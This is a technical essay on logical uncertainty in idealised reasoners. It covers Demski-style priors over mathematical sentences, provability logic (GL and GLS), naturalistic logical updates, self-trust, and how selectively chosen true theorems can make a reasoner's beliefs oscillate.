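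A Bayesian could object that no new rule is necessary. In the coin example, you learned that the coin on the left landed heads, which is more specific than learning that at least one coin did, and ordinary conditioning on it gives 1/2. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with adding such details to the evidence, but he doubts that it works in general. A complete description of how one learned something would be bafflingly complex, and nobody could have assigned probabilities in advance to everything that follows from it. The stronger reasoner may be in a better position than most observers to add these details, since a proof is a finite list of sentences that it can store and examine.

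Arithmetic raises another difficulty because Yablo treats truthmakers as identical if they obtain in the same possible worlds. A correct computation has the same result in every possible world, so on this definition the facts that φ(1) holds, that φ(2) holds and so on are a single truthmaker. The reasoner could not even ask whether its proofs reflect one fact or five. To use the rule, it would need a looser notion of possibility, such as Hacking's, on which anything the person has not yet ruled out is possible.

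## Can a reasoner start out ignorant of logic and condition on each proof?

The two-update problem would disappear if the reasoner conditioned on its own proofs as well as on reported ones. To do so, it needs a prior under which theorems start out uncertain. Demski therefore looked at priors that contain no logic. Such a prior assigns a probability to every way of labelling sentences true or false, including contradictory ways. When the reasoner receives a proof, it rules out the labellings that the proof shows to be inconsistent and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A proof then has the same effect whoever found it, and the reasoner adopts an axiom simply by conditioning on it.

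### Independent coin tosses

The simplest prior of this kind treats each sentence's truth value as a separate fair coin toss. Even φ and φ∨ψ ("φ or ψ") are independent until the reasoner learns how they are connected.

Suppose the reasoner learns that φ implies ψ, where ψ is a sentence that no earlier proof has involved. Since ψ has probability 1/2 given φ, the odds on φ halve. Three such proofs, each with a new ψ, lower the odds from 1:1 to 1:8 and the probability of φ from 1/2 to 1/9. A proof that such a sentence implies φ doubles the odds.

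Every sentence φ has endlessly many consequences, and endlessly many sentences imply it, since φ implies φ∨ψ and φ∧ψ implies φ for any ψ. Demski concludes that the probability of φ can converge only to 0 or 1, and that if φ is undecidable, the order of the proof search can determine which. Ten proofs that φ implies a different new sentence each time lower its probability from 1/2 to 0.001, and twenty proofs that other new sentences imply φ then raise it to 0.999. If the search alternates between the two kinds of proof, the probability switches between 1/2 and 1/3 forever.

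These swings occur because the reasoner learns logic one piece at a time. Let D be the sentence φ∨ψ. Learning that φ implies D lowers the probability of φ to 1/3. Learning that ψ implies D then raises it to 2/5, and learning that D is false when φ and ψ are both false brings it back to 1/2. But the search can always move on to another new sentence before it has finished with D.

A reasoner that learned everything about "or" in one step still could not generalise. Let H be the statement that φ(n) holds for every n.

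| What the reasoner learns | Odds on H | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| H implies φ(1) | 1:2 | 0.33 |
| φ(1) is true | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| H implies φ(2) | 1:2 | 0.33 |
| φ(2) is true | 1:1 | 0.50 |

Each case that holds doubles the odds on H, as in the earlier toy model, but learning that H implies the case has already halved them. For the first case, the two facts together are equivalent to φ(1), and the coin for φ(1) was independent of the coin for H. After a million confirmed cases, H is still at 1/2. Once the reasoner learns that H implies the next case, it gives that case a probability of 2/3, the same as it gave φ(1). Teaching it the implications in advance doesn't help either, because after n of them H has probability 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which goes to zero as n grows.

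So this prior removes the difference between finding a proof and being told of one, but only by making examples useless to everyone. Demski attributed this to the prior being too simple. The more proofs have already connected φ to other sentences, the less the next proof should change φ's probability.

### Random programs that print truth values

A prior that can learn from examples has to make some patterns of truth values more likely than others. The best-known way to do this comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Take a universal machine, which can run any program, and use random coin tosses as its program. The machine prints 0s and 1s one after another and can never change what it has printed. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines the probability of a string x as

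M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers the minimal programs p whose output starts with x. To apply this to logic, number all the sentences and read the nth digit as the truth value of the nth sentence.

Suppose two ten-bit programs start with equal weight. One prints 1s forever, and the other copies out whatever coin tosses follow it. After a hundred 1s, the first still has all of its weight, while the second has only 2^(−100) of its weight left. The reasoner now strongly expects another 1. If it had treated the bits as independent coin tosses, the earlier 1s would not have changed its prediction.

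The requirement that the labels be consistent causes the trouble. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, report that any program with access to random bits has probability zero of printing a complete and consistent set of truth values for PA. This is more surprising than the fact that no ordinary program can print one, because a random process can easily do some things no ordinary program can, such as printing a sequence that no program computes.

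The reason is that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences. Suppose a random process did succeed with positive probability. Then, by a theorem of measure theory, its chance of success is above 3/4 after some finite sequence of coin tosses. A program could start from that sequence and, for any sentence φ, add up the probabilities of the continuations that print 1 for φ, and separately those that print 0, until one sum passes 1/4. It would answer "yes" if the sum for 1 passes first and "no" if the sum for 0 does. One sum must eventually pass 1/4, because every successful run prints 1 or 0 for φ. If φ is a theorem, every successful run prints 1, so the sum for 0 stays below 1/4 and the answer is "yes". If PA refutes φ, the answer is "no" for the same reason. The program would therefore separate the two sets, which is impossible.

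Conditioning on the whole of logic therefore means dividing zero by zero. The reasoner can still condition on any finite batch of proofs and try to take a limit as the batches grow. But Bienvenu and Porter also show that the probability that the first n truth values begin some consistent completion falls to zero as n grows, at a rate that a program can bound. Demski expected that taking limits would bring back the problem from the coin tosses, where the answer depended on the order of the proofs.

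### Programs with a halting oracle

Benja Fallenstein suggested giving the random programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A search for a contradiction halts exactly when one exists. With the oracle, a program can therefore go through the sentences in order and print 1 if a sentence is consistent with PA and the earlier answers, and 0 if it isn't. This gives a complete and consistent labelling. If the program is 500 bits long, the coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−500), which is not zero, so conditioning on logic is now well defined.

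According to Demski, the resulting prior is in effect a mixture of all approximable distributions. A distribution is approximable if some program produces estimates that converge to its probabilities. The mixture includes any prior over logic that a reasoner could hope to use, but it is not itself approximable.

An ordinary program can imitate the oracle if it is allowed to revise its output. It first prints "does not halt" and changes the answer if the program in question halts. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* studies machines that can revise their output any number of times. Some of them never settle on an output, and no program can determine which ones do, even if it may revise its answer finitely many times before getting it right.

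Schmidhuber also gives a proof by Marcus Hutter that no approximable distribution P can contain a fixed share of every approximable distribution. Hutter divides the possible outputs into blocks, with at least 2n outputs in block n. In each block, he picks the output to which P gives the least probability and defines Q to give that output n times as much. The least likely of 2n outputs has at most 1/(2n) of the block's probability, so Q's total is at most 1/2. With some care over near ties, converging estimates of P yield converging estimates of Q, so Q is approximable too. But Q exceeds P at the chosen output in block n by a factor of n, which grows without limit, so P cannot contain any fixed share of Q. A mixture of all approximable distributions contains a fixed share of each, so it is not approximable.

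Other attractive priors have the same defect. Garrabrant and colleagues mention one from 2013 in *Logical Induction*. Sawin and Demski proved that it has no computable approximation.

### Programs that list sentences

No ordinary program can print the truth values of all sentences in order, but a program can list the theorems of PA in whatever order it finds them. *The two update problem part 3* therefore considers random programs that print sentences instead of truth values. Logic now has positive probability, because some finite program lists exactly its theorems. To condition on consistency, the reasoner draws many programs, spends more and more time searching their lists for contradictions, and eliminates any program whose list turns out to contain one.

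This does converge, but not to a coherent set of probabilities, since a program need not list either X or ¬X. If a third of the programs list X, a third list ¬X and a third list neither, the probabilities of X and ¬X add up to 2/3. Adding to each list everything that follows from it ensures that a sentence is never more probable than its consequences, but the sum still falls short of 1. The result is a version of Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that allows some belief to be assigned to neither a statement nor its negation.

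It also has the problem that two ways of updating give different answers. Suppose three programs are equally likely. One lists X and Y, one lists only ¬X, and one lists only ¬Y. If the reasoner learns that the program it drew lists X, only the first program remains, so Y is certain. If it instead updates on X as Dempster and Shafer do, it eliminates only the program that contradicts X and adds X to the list containing ¬Y. Two programs remain, so Y has probability 1/2.

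Demski thought that such a prior would also learn badly. A program that outputs nothing about a difficult sentence makes no prediction that could be wrong, so evidence about that sentence cannot count against it.

The process draws programs repeatedly, as in the original Demski prior, and accepts or discards each program's list as a whole. It eventually draws a program that lists only X and one that lists only ¬X, and it has to accept one of them, so the probabilities of X and ¬X add up to 1. This process defines the modified Demski prior, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* credits to Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant.

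The modified prior can accept infinitely many sentences at once, which the original prior could not. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic as the standard example. If a 100-bit program lists these axioms, the probability that they are all true is at least 2^(−100). Because this is positive, a reasoner that starts without axioms can condition on them.

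*Why the Modified Demski Prior is better than the original* argues that the original prior cannot reliably do the same by drawing the single sentence "everything program T lists is true", because it might first draw "Not every sentence output by T is true". That second sentence can be consistent even if T lists only theorems, because in some models of PA the exception occurs at one of the extra numbers. The process would then never have to give it up. This cannot happen when the process draws the list itself, because the list contains only the sentences that T really prints.

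Drawing whole lists also lets the reasoner trust a theorem before it has found a proof. At stage n, Garrabrant and colleagues' approximation in *Inductive Coherence* draws about 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and looks for contradictions that can be proved in length up to 2ⁿ. As n grows, the draws almost certainly include any given fast program that lists only theorems, and the consistency check catches any earlier list that conflicts with it. From then on, the estimates for that program's theorems stay close to 1, even if their shortest proofs are far too long to find. However, Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect this method to give a distant digit of pi a 1/10 chance of being 7.

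The two updates still differ, for the same reason as with the original prior. When a contradiction arises, the process discards one list and continues, whereas conditioning discards the whole run.

### Backup machines

To avoid repeated draws, each random program has to assign a truth value to every sentence on its own. An ordinary program can't do this consistently, and a program that can revise its output without limit may never settle on an answer. *The two update problem part 3* describes a compromise called a backup machine, proposed by either Garrabrant or Fallenstein, which can revise each place in its output only a limited number of times.

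Every place on the tape has an edit mark, which starts at 0. The machine may change a place only while that place's mark is 0. After the change, the mark becomes 1 and all the marks to its right go back to 0.

Suppose a tape has three places for the truth values of three sentences, and only the labelling 100 is consistent. The machine starts with 000 and searches for contradictions. Each time it refutes the current labelling, it changes the last 0 to a 1.

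| Change | Place changed | Tape | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 3 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 2 | 011 | 010 |
| 3 | 3 | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 111 | 101 |
| 6 | 2 | 101 | 110 |
| 7 | 3 | 100 | 111 |

A mark of 1 shows that the machine has already tried both values in that place, given the values to its left. The marks for three places form a binary number from 0 to 7. Every permitted change increases this number, so a tape with three places can change at most seven times. Place 1 changes at most once, place 2 twice and place 3 four times. *The two update problem part 3* gives a limit of n changes for place n, but its rule allows 2^(n−1). Either limit is finite, so every place eventually settles, but someone looking at the tape generally can't tell whether a place has settled yet.

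Demski's own example is a machine that starts with 0 everywhere and switches a sentence to 1 when a background program lists it. If that program lists the theorems of PA, an undecidable sentence and its negation both stay at 0, so the labelling is not consistent. The search in the table avoids this because, when extended to all sentences, it ends with a complete and consistent labelling, provided PA is consistent. Since a finite program can carry out the search, consistent labellings have positive probability, and the reasoner can condition on logic directly. Every program also has to label every sentence 0 or 1, so Demski thought this prior was unlikely to have the learning problem of priors that list sentences.

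It is unclear whether the conditioned distribution is approximable. The distribution before conditioning is approximable because every run settles, so the share of runs whose current output has a given beginning converges to the right probability. Schmidhuber proves a similar result for machines that can revise their output only by moving it later in alphabetical order, which are close relatives of backup machines.

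Conditioning on logic adds another limit. Let c(n) be the probability that the first n truth values a backup machine settles on are consistent with PA and each other. A program can approximate c(n) for any given n. As n grows, c(n) falls towards the probability that the whole labelling is consistent, which the reasoner has to divide by. But a labelling that is consistent for the first million sentences can still become inconsistent later, and nobody has shown how a program could work out, even by revising its guesses, how large n must be for c(n) to be close to that probability.

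Demski wrote that he and his colleagues had not spent much time on this question, and *The two update problem part 1* reports that he and Garrabrant had moved on to other problems. Nobody appears to have answered it since. Demski also sketched stronger backup machines, which set their own limit on how often they may revise a place and can wait until the first revision to set it. He did not show that these would be any easier to condition.

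*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* questions whether a prior needs to give positive probability to an infinite list of sentences. If a program has printed a thousand sentences, all of them true, the reasoner can trust the next one without giving positive probability to the whole list, which it cannot know in advance. The essay therefore draws programs that accept or reject a given string of sentences within a time limit. Its author expects that a computer could then estimate any probability to a chosen accuracy in a known time, which is impossible if it has to wait to see whether a program will ever list a sentence φ. The essay presents much of its argument as a sketch, and a later note points out a gap. A rule that has fitted every theorem so far can reach a point where it rejects both φ and ¬φ, so the reasoner comes to expect that the rule will eventually stop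 applying, even if the rule is a law of logic.

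## Does treating all proofs alike, whatever their source, remove the paradox?

Priors that start without any logic either fail to generalise or are hard to condition. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski proposes starting the reasoner with propositional logic and the general principles of provability. The reasoner learns everything else by conditioning on the fact that something is provable, whoever found the proof. Demski offered this as a way around Christiano's paradox.

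### Conditioning on provability

Let C be the statement that exactly one of a finite set of sentences is true. Demski calls such a set a partition of truth, and most logical facts can be put in this form. For example, φ implies ψ when exactly one of the sentences ¬φ and φ∧ψ is true. A reasoner is coherent relative to C if its probabilities for the sentences in the set add up to 1.

A prior P has a naturalistic logical update if conditioning on □C makes it coherent relative to C, for every C that PA proves. For a set φ1, …, φk this means

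P(φ1 | □C) + … + P(φk | □C) = 1.

The set can contain a single sentence φ, so the condition includes P(φ | □φ) = 1 for every theorem φ. The condition cannot apply to every C, provable or not, because if the only sentence in the set were φ∧¬φ, its probability would have to be 1, but the laws of probability make it 0.

The reasoner's beliefs at any time are its prior conditioned on □C for each C proved so far. If a friend reports a proof of φ and the reasoner becomes 99% sure that φ has a proof, it gives φ a probability of at least 0.99. If its own prover finds the proof, the reasoner is certain of □φ and gives φ probability 1. In both cases it believes φ because it believes □φ. Its own prover differs from other sources only in that the reasoner knows this source perfectly.

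### Two logics of provability

To build such a prior, Demski uses provability logic. Its formulas consist of letters, the usual connectives and □, where each letter can stand for any arithmetical sentence. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has these axioms:

- All tautologies.
- □(A→B) → (□A→□B). If an implication and its first part are provable, so is its second part.
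- □(□A→A) → □A. This is Löb's principle, which appeared earlier with 0=1 in place of A.

GL has two rules. One derives B from A and A→B, and the other, necessitation, derives □A once A is a theorem. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that PA proves no matter which sentences replace the letters.

The stronger system GLS starts with all the theorems of GL, adds □A→A for every A, and keeps only the first rule. Solovay also proved that the theorems of GLS are exactly the formulas that are *true* no matter which sentences replace the letters.

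GLS cannot include the necessitation rule. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) points out that GLS proves □(0=1) → 0=1, which amounts to the consistency of PA, but does not prove that this statement is provable. With the necessitation rule, GLS could derive □(□(0=1) → 0=1). Löb's principle would then give □(0=1), and the axiom □(0=1) → 0=1 would give 0=1.

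A program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL. It can also decide whether a formula is a theorem of GLS, by checking whether GL proves that the formula follows from the assumptions □B→B for every boxed part □B of the formula.

### Building the prior

The construction modifies the Demski prior, which draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The modified version uses GLS to test for consistency. It joins the kept sentences and the new one with "and", then replaces every part that isn't propositional logic or a provability claim with a letter. If GLS proves the negation of the result, the process rejects the new sentence.

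Suppose the process draws only from φ, ¬φ, □φ and ¬□φ, each with probability 1/4, and φ becomes a single letter. With GL as the test, all four combinations are consistent and equally likely. With GLS, φ cannot be both provable and false, so drawing □φ first forces φ, and drawing ¬φ first forces ¬□φ. The results are as follows.

| φ | □φ | Probability using GL | Probability using GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
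| True | True | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| True | False | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| False | True | 1/4 | 0 |
| False | False | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Under GL, learning that φ is provable leaves it at 1/2. Under GLS, it raises φ from 5/8 to 1.

The GLS prior always has a naturalistic logical update. If □C is on the list, C must be too, because GLS proves □C→C. Exactly one sentence in the set is then on the list, so the probabilities of the sentences in the set, given □C, add up to 1. The reasoner can also always condition on □C when PA proves C. □C is then true, and GLS cannot refute it because GLS proves only truths. The process might therefore draw □C first, so □C has positive probability.

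A computer can in principle calculate these probabilities to any accuracy, though the calculation is far too large to carry out for any realistic set of sentences. The program builds a tree of possible draws and stops each branch when φ or ¬φ joins the list. At least one of the two is always consistent with the list, so if each has at least a 1/1,000 chance of being drawn each time, the chance that neither has joined after 5,000 draws is below 0.7%. The original Demski prior has no such guarantee of accuracy, because no program can carry out its consistency test.

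Demski's main reason for not using GL, by his own account, is that a prover's results would have little effect on belief in the sentences it has proved (see the table). That reason is sound, but his other one is not. He argues that necessitation makes everything true provable, so the reasoner would wrongly believe every sentence to be provable or refutable. But necessitation applies only to theorems, not to sentences that a random process has drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, and in the example GL allows a probability of 1/4 that φ is true but unprovable.

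The prior also differs from a PA-coherent one in the strange cases where proof counts against a statement. The GLS reasoner is certain that PA is consistent and assigns probability zero to there being a proof of this in PA. Paris and Harrington's statement R, which is true but not provable in PA, contains quantifiers, so it is represented by a letter. At first, the GLS reasoner considers a proof of R possible and would treat one as conclusive. Once it learns that R implies the consistency of PA, it rules out a proof of R in PA.

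### Löb's theorem

A reasoner that believes everything it can prove may seem to be in trouble because of Löb's theorem, which says that if PA proves □φ→φ, then PA proves φ. The proof constructs a sentence B that PA can show to be equivalent to □B→φ. It then goes as follows:

1. If B is provable, so is □B→φ. If B is provable, □B is provable as well. So PA proves □B→□φ.
2. By assumption, PA proves □φ→φ. So it proves □B→φ.
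3. This is what B says, so PA proves B and therefore also □B.
4. From □B and □B→φ, PA proves φ.

A theory proves everything, including 0=1, if it contains □φ→φ for every φ, where □ means provable in that same theory. Demski considers whether his reasoner is such a theory. Because P(φ | □φ) = 1, the reasoner gives □φ→φ probability 1.

Demski first replies that the definition of a naturalistic update requires this only when φ is a theorem, in which case Löb's theorem adds nothing new. That reply doesn't cover the GLS prior, which gives □φ→φ probability 1 for every φ. He also replies that believing these implications with probability 1 is very different from adding them to the proof system. The box refers to provability in PA, and PA gains no axioms. Even adding the implications to PA would give a stronger theory with only true axioms, as long as the box still means provability in PA and not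 in the stronger theory.

The drawback is that the reasoner's trust has a limit. Demski compares the reasoner to someone using PA together with the consistency of PA to reason about PA. It trusts any prover that works in PA, but not automatically one that works in that stronger theory. For example, if someone proves R from the axioms of set theory, the reasoner does not thereby get □R to condition on.

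### Why not condition on the truth?

A commenter on Demski's essay found it suspicious that the reasoner conditions on the provability of φ rather than on φ itself. Conditioning on φ would make GLS unnecessary, since the probability of φ would go to 1 under any prior.

Demski replied that a reasoner with such a rule would want to remove it. The GL prior in the table gives φ a probability of 1/2 if φ is provable. Under the rule, a reasoner with this prior will become certain of φ on finding a proof, and will then pay $90 for a ticket worth $100 if φ is true. But its prior values the ticket at only $50 in the cases where it finds a proof, so it expects the rule to lose $40 each time. The GLS reasoner agrees in advance that the ticket will be worth $100 in those cases, so it has no reason to remove the rule.

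The argument assumes that a reasoner should judge its future behaviour by its present beliefs about logic. Demski takes this assumption seriously because of a bet on a digit of pi, which he attributes to Vladimir Slepnev. Omega, a very reliable predictor, computes the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks you for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid the $100 had it been 0. Omega tells you that the digit is 0.

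Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A reasoner will refuse if it already knows the digit and considers only possibilities consistent with it. It does worse by the standards it had before computing the digit, so a reasoner that doesn't yet know the digit has reason not to find out. Good's theorem does not apply because Omega's payment depends on what the reasoner would do with the information.

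Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the policy that looked best under an early prior. To pay in Slepnev's bet, the reasoner needs a prior that still leaves the digit uncertain. *open problem thin logical priors* describes finding a computable prior of this kind as an open problem. Demski also wanted such a reasoner to act like an ordinary one when nobody is predicting or simulating it. The naturalistic condition helps because it makes the part of a policy's value that comes from worlds where C is provable an expected value under beliefs that respect C.

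### Do the cases support the generalisation?

Treating all sources alike removes the difference between Christiano's two reasoners. The stronger one conditions on □φ(1) to □φ(5) when it proves the first five cases, and the weaker one does the same when the machine reports them. If they share a prior, they then assign the same probability to the general statement H, and any further cases the stronger one has proved are extra evidence.

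But the two reasoners could also agree because neither learns anything about H. Either way, their agreement removes the reversal, in which the reasoner with more computing power does worse. Christiano's example also assumes that small cases are good evidence for H, which the naturalistic condition does not guarantee.

In the GLS prior, H becomes a letter, and so does each of its cases unless the case has propositional structure. The prior contains no rule that "every number has φ" implies "3 has φ". In the earlier example with five sentences, A can stand for the general statement and B for one of its cases. The process could draw A→B, and conditioning on B raised the probability of A from 0.44 to 37/67, or about 0.55. If the process could also draw A→¬B with the same chance, B would be irrelevant to A, by symmetry. So B supports A only because the process is more likely to draw A→B than A→¬B.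 A grammar that gives shorter sentences higher probability does make A→B slightly more likely, but the same is true if any other sentence replaces A, including generalisations unrelated to B.

A proof that H implies φ(3) can change the reasoner's beliefs, but it makes no difference once φ(3) itself is proved. If φ(3) is provable, then so is H→φ(3), since anything implies a truth. In GLS, □φ(3) therefore implies □(H→φ(3)). A reasoner that has conditioned on □φ(3) learns nothing from the implication, and one that learned the implication first has the same beliefs after it also conditions on □φ(3). The cancelling updates under the coin-toss prior are a special case of this. Once the five cases are proved, the support they give H depends entirely on correlations that were already in the prior.

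Adding the missing connections to the logic is difficult because some plausible principles are false. A generalisation can be unprovable even when every case of it is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is again the consistency of PA, which PA can prove case by case but not in general. Valery Vardanyan showed in 1986 that there is also no complete list of correct principles to add, since no program can list the formulas with quantifiers that PA proves under every reading. Ana Borges and Joost Joosten later found a decidable fragment, but it has no negation or implication, and Demski's construction needs both.

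The reasoner is also still omniscient about propositional logic and GLS. For a 600-digit number N, one can write a propositional formula that describes a multiplication circuit and expresses that no two smaller numbers multiply to N. The formula is a tautology exactly when N is prime. If N is prime, the GLS reasoner must give the formula probability 1 from the start, although it can be unsure of the arithmetical sentence "N is prime". A real program would need time to discover that the formula is a tautology and would have to use a provisional probability until then. Being told that it is a tautology could again change the program's beliefs differently from discovering it.

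### Failed searches and Demski's retreat

Demski acknowledges several limits of the construction. He had not shown that the reasoner's probabilities converge to anything coherent as it proves more theorems. The probabilities also fail a stricter requirement called uniform coherence, which concerns whole sequences of related sentences.

The reasoner also cannot yet learn from failed searches. If a long search for a proof of φ finds nothing, φ should become less credible. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of length at most n". The probability laws already require that

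P(φ) = P(φ | □ₙφ) × P(□ₙφ) + P(φ | ¬□ₙφ) × P(¬□ₙφ).

Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.6 to φ and 0.3 to □ₙφ, the statement that φ has a proof of length at most n. If such a proof would make φ certain, finding none must lower the probability of φ to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But in the GLS prior, a short proof need not make φ certain, because the prior treats □ₙφ as just another sentence letter. Demski suggests adding □ₙφ→□φ for every n, but does not show that the resulting prior would still be well defined and computable.

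In *Questioning GLS Coherence*, Demski gave up the more basic claim that the reasoner would treat another computer with the same logic like its own prover. The reasoner observes that the other machine printed φ, but GLS does not connect this to □φ. In the small example, if the printout is unrelated to the other sentences, φ stays at 5/8. When the reasoner's own prover prints φ, the design feeds □φ directly into its beliefs and φ goes to 1. Demski concluded that the updates were not really naturalistic, because the reasoner again trusts its own prover in a way it doesn't trust others. One could try to add the fact that everything the other machine prints is provable, but this is a statement about all its printouts, and GLS would represent it as a propositional letter.

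Demski also decided that he had confused two kinds of endorsement. A reasoner *Bayes-endorses* its future self if the future self's beliefs after a proof match the reasoner's current probabilities conditional on that proof. It *plan-endorses* its future self if it would choose the same plans as its future self. A reasoner that would adopt its future self's probabilities if it knew them meets Skyrms's condition for a learning experience, and this is enough for plan-endorsement.

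Suppose the reasoner gives H a probability of 0.4 conditional on five cases being proved. It expects its future self to study the proofs and arrive at 0.9 with probability 1/3 or 0.15 with probability 2/3, which average to 0.4. Neither result equals 0.4, so the reasoner does not Bayes-endorse its future self, but it would defer to either result. The two kinds of endorsement coincide only if the reasoner knows exactly how its future self will react to the proofs.

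This undermines the reply about the $90 ticket. The reply shows that a reasoner will resist a future self it does not trust, but a reasoner can trust a future self whose beliefs do not follow from conditioning on □φ alone. Demski concluded that GLS coherence solves the two-update problem but sacrifices nearly every other property he had wanted.

### Self-trust without provability logic

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) moves further in this direction. It studies when an agent has no incentive to modify itself. Earlier results concerned agents that act only on what they can prove, for which Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. The 2025 proofs use probabilities and expected utility, without using □φ→φ. In one result, an updateless agent that chooses its response to each observation separately never strictly prefers to modify itself if it knows its own decision rule and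 meets some strong assumptions. One of these is that its choices in different situations do not work against each other. This result supports Demski's retreat, since the agent can trust itself without a naturalistic logical update.

Demski and colleagues also admit that the early beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power may be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for choosing policies. The essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects more strongly that an agent that is updateless about logic may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The GLS prior is open to this criticism because, if it treats the cases of H as irrelevant to H, a reasoner that later learns they are relevant will still judge its policies as if they were irrelevant.

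As a remedy, Demski and colleagues want the agent to act on its updated beliefs unless it has a good reason not to. In their example, you see some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Omega then tosses the coin, asks you for $10 on heads, and pays you $100 on tails if you would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what you would do after those particular practice tosses, you should estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to extend this approach to mathematics, because it is unclear what counts as an observation when a reasoner has only been thinking.

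One option is to condition on the reasoner's whole new state of belief. In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor, a reasoner that meets the criterion in *Logical Induction*, and adds probabilities for sentences that list everything it will believe tomorrow. Conditional on tomorrow's list giving φ a probability of 0.9, the reasoner must give φ a probability of 0.9 today. Its unconditional probability for φ today must equal the average over the possible lists. Every change of mind, including one that follows a proof, then counts as conditioning on the new list. However, a reasoner can satisfy these rules by being certain that its beliefs won't change, in which case it gave any actual change probability zero. The rules also allow a reported proof to change the list differently from a proof the reasoner finds, and Christiano's paradox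 is about that difference.

Demski and colleagues mention another constraint, proposed by Martín Soto, that applies directly to generalisations. A reasoner should believe that any particular number has φ to the extent that it believes every number does. If this only means that H may not be more probable than any of its cases, Christiano's stronger reasoner already complies, since it gives H a probability of 0.1 and the proved cases a probability of 1. If it means that the prior must be certain that H implies each case, then conditioning on an uncertain case raises the probability of H, as in the toy model, whether the reasoner proves the case or hears of a proof. Demski and colleagues want the constraint for choosing policies and only conjecture that some version of it will help.

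## Can true proofs be chosen so as to mislead a reasoner?

A reasoner that treats all proofs alike is misled just as much by a bad selection of proofs from its own prover as by one from someone else. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone can make the reasoner almost certain that a statement is false, then almost certain that it is true, and so on indefinitely, by showing it only genuine theorems. Demski calls whoever selects the proofs a troll, and a reasoner that can be manipulated this way trollable.

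### Garrabrant's version

The simpler version of the proof is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. It concerns a reasoner that conditions on theorems themselves, not on their provability, and it makes three assumptions about the prior P:

- A program can compute it.
- It is coherent relative to propositional logic.
- It gives no theorem of PA probability zero, so the reasoner can always condition on a theorem.

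For any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some theorem t of PA has P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. If every theorem instead had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing P(s | x) for each sentence s and checking whether the result is above 1/2. No program can separate the two sets, so such a t must exist.

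The troll doesn't even have to search for t. It can reuse the program D from the proof that no program separates the two sets, and have D output 0 if P("D outputs 1" | x) is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Whichever of "D outputs 1" and "D does not output 1" is true is then a theorem with probability at most 1/2 given x. (If D can only approximate the reasoner's probabilities, the limit becomes something like 0.51, which hardly matters.)

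The troll now shows the reasoner x→t, which is a theorem because t is a theorem. As in the Banach–Tarski example, this multiplies the odds on x by P(t | x), so they fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities satisfy the same three assumptions, so the troll can pick a new theorem and repeat the step. After ten steps, odds that started even are at most 1 to 1,024.

To raise the probability of x, the troll does the same thing to ¬x. It finds a theorem t with P(t | ¬x) ≤ 1/2 and shows the reasoner ¬x→t, which at least doubles the odds on x. Moving the probability of x from 1% to 99% means multiplying its odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801, so fourteen theorems are enough, and another fourteen can bring it back down. If x is undecidable, and the reasoner never gives probability zero to anything that PA leaves open, the troll can repeat this cycle forever, so that the probability of x never converges.

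### Why the reasoner goes along with it

The reasoner applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Suppose the troll has shown it x→t₁ to x→t₁₀. All ten implications are trivially true if x is false, but if x is true, each had at most an even chance of being true given the earlier ones, so the reasoner gives all ten less than one chance in a thousand of holding. Since they do hold, it concludes that x is probably false. Demski says in *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* that the troll looks extraordinarily lucky to the reasoner, which doesn't learn better as the luck continues. In fact, the troll chose those theorems because the reasoner doubted them, so no luck is involved.

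The reasoner would even welcome the troll, because by Good's theorem it expects free information to improve its decisions. It would also see any other way of responding to proofs as a loss of expected utility. Demski argues that we don't have to accept its judgment. From the outside, we can see that the reasoner assigns an unreasonably low probability to something that can easily happen.

The troll must show the reasoner x→t without revealing that t is a theorem. As in the earlier example with the Riemann hypothesis and the digit of pi, a reasoner that reads the proof of x→t and notices that it proves t without using x can undo the change in its belief about x, provided that it considers t unrelated to x. Garrabrant's argument applies to a reasoner that conditions only on the sentence the troll shows it.

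### A troll that lists every theorem

Demski hoped at first that a successful troll would need more computing power than its victim. His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches an argument against this. The troll can simply go through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, in any order, and put "if x, then" in front of each. After n of these, the odds on x are

P(x ∧ y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₙ) / P(¬x).

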